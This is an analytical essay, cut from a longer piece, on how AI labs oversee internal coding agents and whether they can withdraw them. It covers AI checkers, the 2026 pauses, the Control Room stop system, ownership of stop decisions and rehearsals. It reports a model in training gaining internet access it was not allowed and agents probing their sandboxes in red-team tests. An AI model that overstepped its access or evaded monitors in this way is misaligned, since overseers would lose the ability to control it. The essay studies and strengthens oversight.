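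He also argues that people can still check the work after it is automated. Agents could keep working while people evaluate the results and intervene when they find a problem. This removes the delay that makes human review unpopular, but it works only for mistakes the lab can still undo when somebody finds them.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that a chain of checks could fail even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a lab where each generation of agents helps to research whether the next is safe. Suppose the agents write ten papers, all suggesting that the next generation is safe. If each paper had a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten relied on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Anyone who treated the papers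 as separate evidence would be far too confident, even if the agents had reported the uncertainty in each paper honestly.

They also expect people to have trouble finding agents' errors, partly because training on people's approval favours work that looks right. Some errors may be unlike any a human researcher would make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals to the model what the test is for. A lab could have an agent pick a few key papers for staff to read closely, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice.

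This argument is about what could happen and includes no measurement of how often it does. It applies much more to safety research than to daily maintenance. Somebody may notice within weeks that a bad repair to the export has produced numbers that make no sense, but a bad safety assessment may show up only after the lab has deployed the model. Weaker trusted models are therefore a better substitute for staff in checking repairs than in assessing the safety of the next generation of models.

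### If nobody can follow the checker's reasons

Suppose the checker meets every condition and catches nearly all faults. It objects to an agent's change to the scheduler with a forty-page explanation of how thousands of jobs interact, and the agent replies with forty pages of its own. The code owner can't follow either document, but she knows that 95% of the checker's past objections were right, so she refuses the change.

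She is probably right to refuse, and she understands her reason for refusing. But her reason is about the checker, and she would have refused any other change it objected to. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she still has formal authority, but real authority over the change has passed from the agent to the checker. The lab is better off if the checker's congruence is higher than the agent's, but its staff decide no more than they did before.

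Staff can still have real authority over which model does the checking and what it must flag, provided they can tell whether the checker works. The 95% figure comes from cases where someone later found out who was right. For a scheduler, breakdowns provide such cases. For research into whether the next model is safe, the answer may come too late, and staff might have to ask another AI how reliable the checker has been. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI's warning that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". A good checker would make that situation less dangerous, but staff still wouldn't understand the research. The most powerful people at the lab might then be the few who can change the checker's instructions, and they would know little more than the code owner about what each change would do.

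## Can a lab withdraw access from agents it depends on?

When a trusted checker catches an agent doing something seriously wrong, the code owner can refuse the change. But the agent still has its credentials and will soon start another job. To prevent that, the lab has to withdraw the credentials or stop the model altogether, and nobody disputes its right to do so.

A lab's right to withdraw an agent's access is more certain than its ability to do so. Somebody has to be able to cut the agent off quickly in a way it can't undo, the lab has to be willing to lose the agent's work, and staff have to know what else will fail once the agent is gone. Those other failures are easy to overlook because they may not appear on the first day.

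Suppose the agent that repaired the nightly export did so well that other teams gave its account more work, including renewing the digital certificates that the lab's storage machines use to recognise each other. The security team can revoke the account's credentials in a minute, and the lab can easily spare one agent. But nine days after the team revokes them, the certificates expire, the storage machines reject every connection, and training stops. By then, few people will connect the failure to the revoked account.

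### Twelve days without the passwords

In 2008, San Francisco lost control of its computer network to a single employee. Terry Childs, a network engineer, had built much of the fibre network that carried the city's email, payroll and law-enforcement records, and only he had the passwords to administer it. On 9 July, managers who were taking him off the network asked for the passwords, and he gave them ones that didn't work. Police arrested him a few days later.

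The city remained locked out until 21 July, when the mayor, Gavin Newsom, visited Childs in jail and Childs gave him the real passwords. A jury convicted Childs of a felony in 2010, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A court later ordered him to pay the city about $1.5 million, and a California appeal court upheld the conviction in 2013.

The network kept running for all 12 days, but the city couldn't administer it. The city owned the equipment and could have reset it by hand. According to prosecutors, though, Childs had set up some devices to lose their settings if they lost power, so a reset could have brought the network down.

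San Francisco went as far as jailing Childs, but it lacked the technical means to do without him and didn't know what would break if it tried. Nobody could stand in for him, which is one of the conditions for power in Hickson and colleagues' theory.

A lab is better off than San Francisco was in one respect, because it issues its agents' credentials and can cancel them without the agents' help. As long as agents don't run the system that issues credentials, they can't lock staff out as Childs did. But San Francisco got its network back by persuading Childs to talk, and a lab that has stopped its agents because it no longer trusts them can't rely on what they say they were maintaining.

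### What the labs stopped in 2026

AI companies cut off their own models several times in 2026, and these pauses are the best evidence of what they can do without.

The smallest pause involved a model for long tasks that OpenAI was using internally. When problems emerged, OpenAI paused the model, used the failures to build better tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. Several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, according to IT Brief UK, a technology news site. OpenAI made the new controls deliberately conservative at first and has since adjusted them to interrupt the model less. The pause probably caused little disruption, because OpenAI had started with limited access and few people could have come to rely on the model.

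The pauses that followed the July attack on Hugging Face were much more disruptive. After shutting down its container service, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more limited way to run code, and staff then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume.

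OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the cost.

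OpenAI could stop nearly everything at once, but it needed much longer to work out what could safely restart. Four weeks after the shutdown, many jobs involving Astra, its most capable model at the time, were still on hold.

Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Tens of thousands of agents were still working there in August, so most of them presumably kept working through the pause. The delay would have affected Anthropic's future models more than the daily running of its infrastructure.

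OpenAI's September pause came closest to taking agents away from the staff who use them. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped all use of them with tools. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Frontier models now train without internet access.

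News reports of the restart cover the repairs but not how staff worked during the pause. Because the pause applied only to the most capable models, staff could presumably still use weaker agents, and might have asked the stronger models questions without giving them tools. The 11-day pause included eight working days, and the company evidently kept operating. The pause didn't make it less dependent on agents. By November, its agents were running for 84% more hours per human workday than in mid-August.

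OpenAI also relied on agents to end the pause. It had teams of them try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

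Using agents for such tests is sensible, since they find flaws that people miss. In August, OpenAI wrote that it expected models would soon do most security work, including defence against other models. But if a lab relied on its best agents for all its security testing and then withdrew them, it couldn't find out whether it was safe to bring them back. It would need people or older models that could do at least some of the testing.

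### From a flag to a stop

Pistillo and colleagues describe the incident that led to the September pause. The flag reached a person within 18 minutes, but the run continued for two and a half hours after that person began reviewing it, so almost nine tenths of the delay came during human review.

In August, OpenAI published a rule that gives its safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to either dismiss the most serious alarms as false or pause the activity. If that rule applied to the September flag, staff took five times as long as it allows. The published times don't show whether they spent those hours deciding or looking for a way to end the run.

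In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that helps with the second problem. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets an identification number, and any job that uses agents must have an approved safety case. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has signaled Control Room to end the job, Control Room denies permission and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds.

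OpenAI built the check into the software that runs its models because research code varies from team to team and changes often. Researchers don't have to remember to include an off switch in each new experiment. If Control Room fails, every request is refused, so a breakdown can't leave agents running unchecked. This is safer, but a fault in one service can halt research across the company. Control Room should therefore be one of the systems that agents can't change by themselves.

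The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitor has decided to stop the job. Cutting off a model's output also doesn't undo its work. A program the agent started an hour ago may still be running, and the code it merged last week is still in the repository. Staff would have to find and reverse these changes separately, which again requires knowing what the agent did.

OpenAI now halts training work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This works because a model in training has no legitimate reason to be online. The rule is harder to apply to the agents that staff use every day, because connecting to an outside site may be part of their work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that employees can give those agents access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages,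 code and internal infrastructure.

People will hesitate to stop an agent if stopping is disruptive and most alarms are false. Suppose one alarm in 100 is real. Stopping at once is then worthwhile only if a real incident would do more than 100 times as much harm as a stop. If the lab can make stops a tenth as harmful, for example by halting one job instead of a whole cluster and saving its progress, an incident has to do only a tenth as much harm as before to justify one. A reviewer who can restart a job in five minutes will stop it much more readily than one who might lose a week of training.

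### What would two weeks without agents cost?

At OpenAI's November figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday, a lab that withdrew all its agents for two weeks (ten working days) would lose 57 agent workdays per researcher.

This figure measures running time, which can overstate the agents' value because they fail at many of their tasks and several may try the same thing at once. In OpenAI's survey of its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. By that valuation, a team without agents for ten working days would lose the equivalent of about four human workdays per member, a fourteenth of the running-time figure. Even this lower estimate is a substantial loss, equal to two fifths of the team's capacity over those days.

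The infrastructure would also keep breaking while the agents were away. The scheduler in the earlier example has 400 faults a year, so about 15 would occur in two weeks. Each of the eight engineers would get about two, no more than they handled before agents took over. But each has repaired only one fault in the past year and has never debugged the new code, so a repair that used to take an afternoon might take days.

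If the lab had cut the team to two engineers because the agents were doing well, each would face seven or eight faults in those two weeks. How hard it is to withdraw agents therefore depends partly on hiring decisions made long before, when nobody was considering a withdrawal. A manager who saves a salary by not replacing an engineer also makes it harder for the lab to do without its agents.

A lab could instead keep its agents and monitor them more closely. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output. For most problems, closer monitoring is probably better than withdrawing access, but it doesn't help if the lab has also lost confidence in the monitors.

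### Who has the authority to stop?

A lab can have an off switch for its AI agents and still lose time finding out who is allowed to use it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) tried to identify who is responsible for that decision in a generic lab that uses coding agents internally. They reconstructed the lab from company safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. The four authors include one from the University of Oxford and one from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

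They used three methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis treats the published documents as a design. For each action meant to keep the system safe, the analyst asks who takes it, what it acts on, and how that person finds out whether it worked.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis is a method for finding how each action could lead to harm if someone omits it, does it incorrectly or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. In one of its results, which closely matches the September incident, the safety team orders an agent's shutdown too late, either because the warning reaches them slowly or because the company's procedure takes too long after they have correctly recognized the need.

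Analysts use the Functional Resonance Analysis Method to find trouble that builds up when everybody is doing their job tolerably well. For example, staff grant exceptions to an agent's permissions, remove alarms that never seem to detect anything, and keep the same review rules as the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable but reduces the margin for error.

The first method showed that the public documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but are much vaguer about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues list four actions for which they found no named owner:

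- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model may access
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and preparing the summaries that California requires every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of a model if confidence in it falls, including by switching to a weaker trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, within 15 days or, if the threat is imminent, 24 hours.

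They also found that an executive safety officer can widen deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but they found no matching role with the authority to narrow deployment.

Their own list of responsibilities complicates this last finding. It gives the same officer a general power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the officer can apparently say no when a company plans how widely to use a model. But no named person seems to have the power to withdraw a model that staff already use, which is the decision a lab would face in an emergency.

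The study covers only published records, so Carlucci and colleagues don't claim that these jobs have no owners in practice. The pauses of 2026 show that people at OpenAI and Anthropic could order a stop. Other analysts might have divided the responsibilities differently. But an outsider can't check a role that a company hasn't disclosed, and an on-call engineer may not know about it either.

OpenAI's published rules fill part of the gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. This process suits a model release, which a company can discuss for weeks. For emergencies, the August rule makes three teams responsible for pausing suspicious activity within half an hour, but it doesn't settle what happens if the research team wants its run to continue and the security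 team wants to end it.

A lab could name one person on each shift who can stop any agent or run without asking anyone else. That person shouldn't be responsible for delivering the work that a stop would delay. The lab would also have to accept some mistaken stops without blaming anyone, or the person on duty would learn to wait until they were certain.

Someone also needs to be responsible for narrowing permissions when there is no emergency. If staff grant 20 exceptions a month and nobody removes them, after a year agents will have 240 permissions that the original policy didn't allow. If every exception expired after three months unless a person renewed it, there would be about 60 at any time, plus any that staff had renewed. The team that wanted the access would then have to justify keeping it, rather than leaving the security team to justify removing it.

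OpenAI is considering a similar reversal for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A run would then stop unless somebody made the case for continuing it. This requirement would give staff more power than a right to object, provided they understood the case and hadn't simply accepted one an agent had written.

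### Can a company afford to stop while its rivals continue?

Competition is the main reason to doubt that labs would withdraw access when doing so would set back their work. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reported in 2025 that companies' policies shared a commitment to halt development if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready.

Those commitments have since become more conditional. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also allows the company to adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

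Yet both companies stopped work a few months later, although neither could be sure that its rivals would do the same. OpenAI stopped twice within about two months, and the second time it stopped internal use as well as training. These pauses are better evidence than any policy document, since a pause, unlike a promise, costs money. They are also evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible.

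But the pauses were short and followed incidents that had already alarmed the companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, an 11-day pause sets a company back about a tenth of a doubling, even if it makes no progress in the meantime. A three-month pause would set it back three quarters of one. A company that accepted an 11-day pause might well refuse a three-month one, especially if the evidence of danger was ambiguous and its rivals hadn't had a similar scare.

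OpenAI has committed to slow down or stop developing or deploying systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard. In a separate policy post, it promised to work for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop, even if this delays more capable models. A shared standard would reduce the advantage a rival gains by continuing. Until one exists, each company has to judge for itself whether the risk from work it badly wants to finish is unacceptable.

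Competition discourages small withdrawals of access less than large ones, because rivals gain little if a lab takes one group of agents off its access system for a week. A lab that withdraws access early and narrowly may therefore avoid having to choose between a company-wide pause and doing nothing.

### Falling back and practising

The obvious substitute for a suspect model is its predecessor. A lab can keep the older model installed, with its own credentials and enough chips reserved, so that staff can switch to it within minutes. The lab already knows how the older model behaves and has a longer record of its behavior to consult.

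The success rate of OpenAI's agents on longer tasks rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. If better models explained the whole rise, going back to the older model would cut the number of completed tasks by nearly two thirds. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. The older model would do worst on systems that the newer one had rebuilt, since it would have no experience of them.

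The older model may share the fault that prompted the withdrawal, so the lab might also want a fallback from another developer, at least for its most important systems, even if that model is less capable. The lab would have to keep the fallback's permissions narrow, because that model might have problems of its own.

Staff can only learn what a withdrawal will break by trying one. In a rehearsal, the lab would revoke the credentials of one group of agents for a few hours on a quiet day and record everything that stopped working. This would test the infrastructure as well as the people, unlike the manual drills that keep engineers in practice. Four hours every quarter would take up less than 0.2% of those agents' yearly running time.

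A four-hour rehearsal would still miss slower failures, such as certificates that expire after nine days. To find these, staff could leave a small group of agents switched off for a month, or move the clocks forward on a test copy of the system. They could also search the logs for every machine and file that an account has used in the past year. The search would give them a list of possible problems, but they would need to understand the systems to tell which ones matter.

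The first rehearsals would probably be unpleasant. They might show that agents had taken over jobs nobody had assigned to them, or that the instructions for running a system by hand described a version that no longer exists. It is much better to discover these problems in a rehearsal than during an attack. Each rehearsal would also make the next withdrawal easier, so the company would be more willing to order one when it mattered.

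A lab can withdraw access in stages. It could first stop agents from installing changes but still let them read logs and suggest repairs for people to carry out. If that wasn't enough, it could take away their tools so that they could only answer questions. Stopping the model completely would be the last step. This would let staff keep some help with diagnosis for as long as possible, though they would have to treat an untrusted agent's suggestions with suspicion.

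### Orders from outside

Governments may not want to leave the decision to companies. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security emergency authority over AI systems. The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Commerce. In November, Pistillo and colleagues still described both as proposals, so neither gave the government power it could use.

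Courts are another source of pressure. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI then named four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. Assessors can publish their findings, which may persuade a company to act, but that doesn't give them the power to stop a model themselves.

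A government could order a lab to withdraw access from its agents when the company is unwilling to do so itself. Executives who feared losing ground to a rival would have no choice, and if the order covered every leading lab, none would lose ground to the others by obeying. Staff could also stop a run without having to defend the decision to their managers.

However, ordering a lab to stop its agents doesn't give it the technical ability or knowledge to do so. The official who signs the order will know even less about the lab's infrastructure than its staff do. An order to stop all agents would also stop those that repair security flaws, and might switch off the monitors. An order to stop only the dangerous ones would require someone to identify them.

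Pistillo and colleagues propose treating a sharp rise in the time a company takes to deal with flags as an alarm. Officials would then know when to act, but not what to switch off. A company that had rehearsed a withdrawal could give them a list of what to stop first and what to leave running. Without that list, the company would have to guess, and officials would have little choice but to approve its guess.
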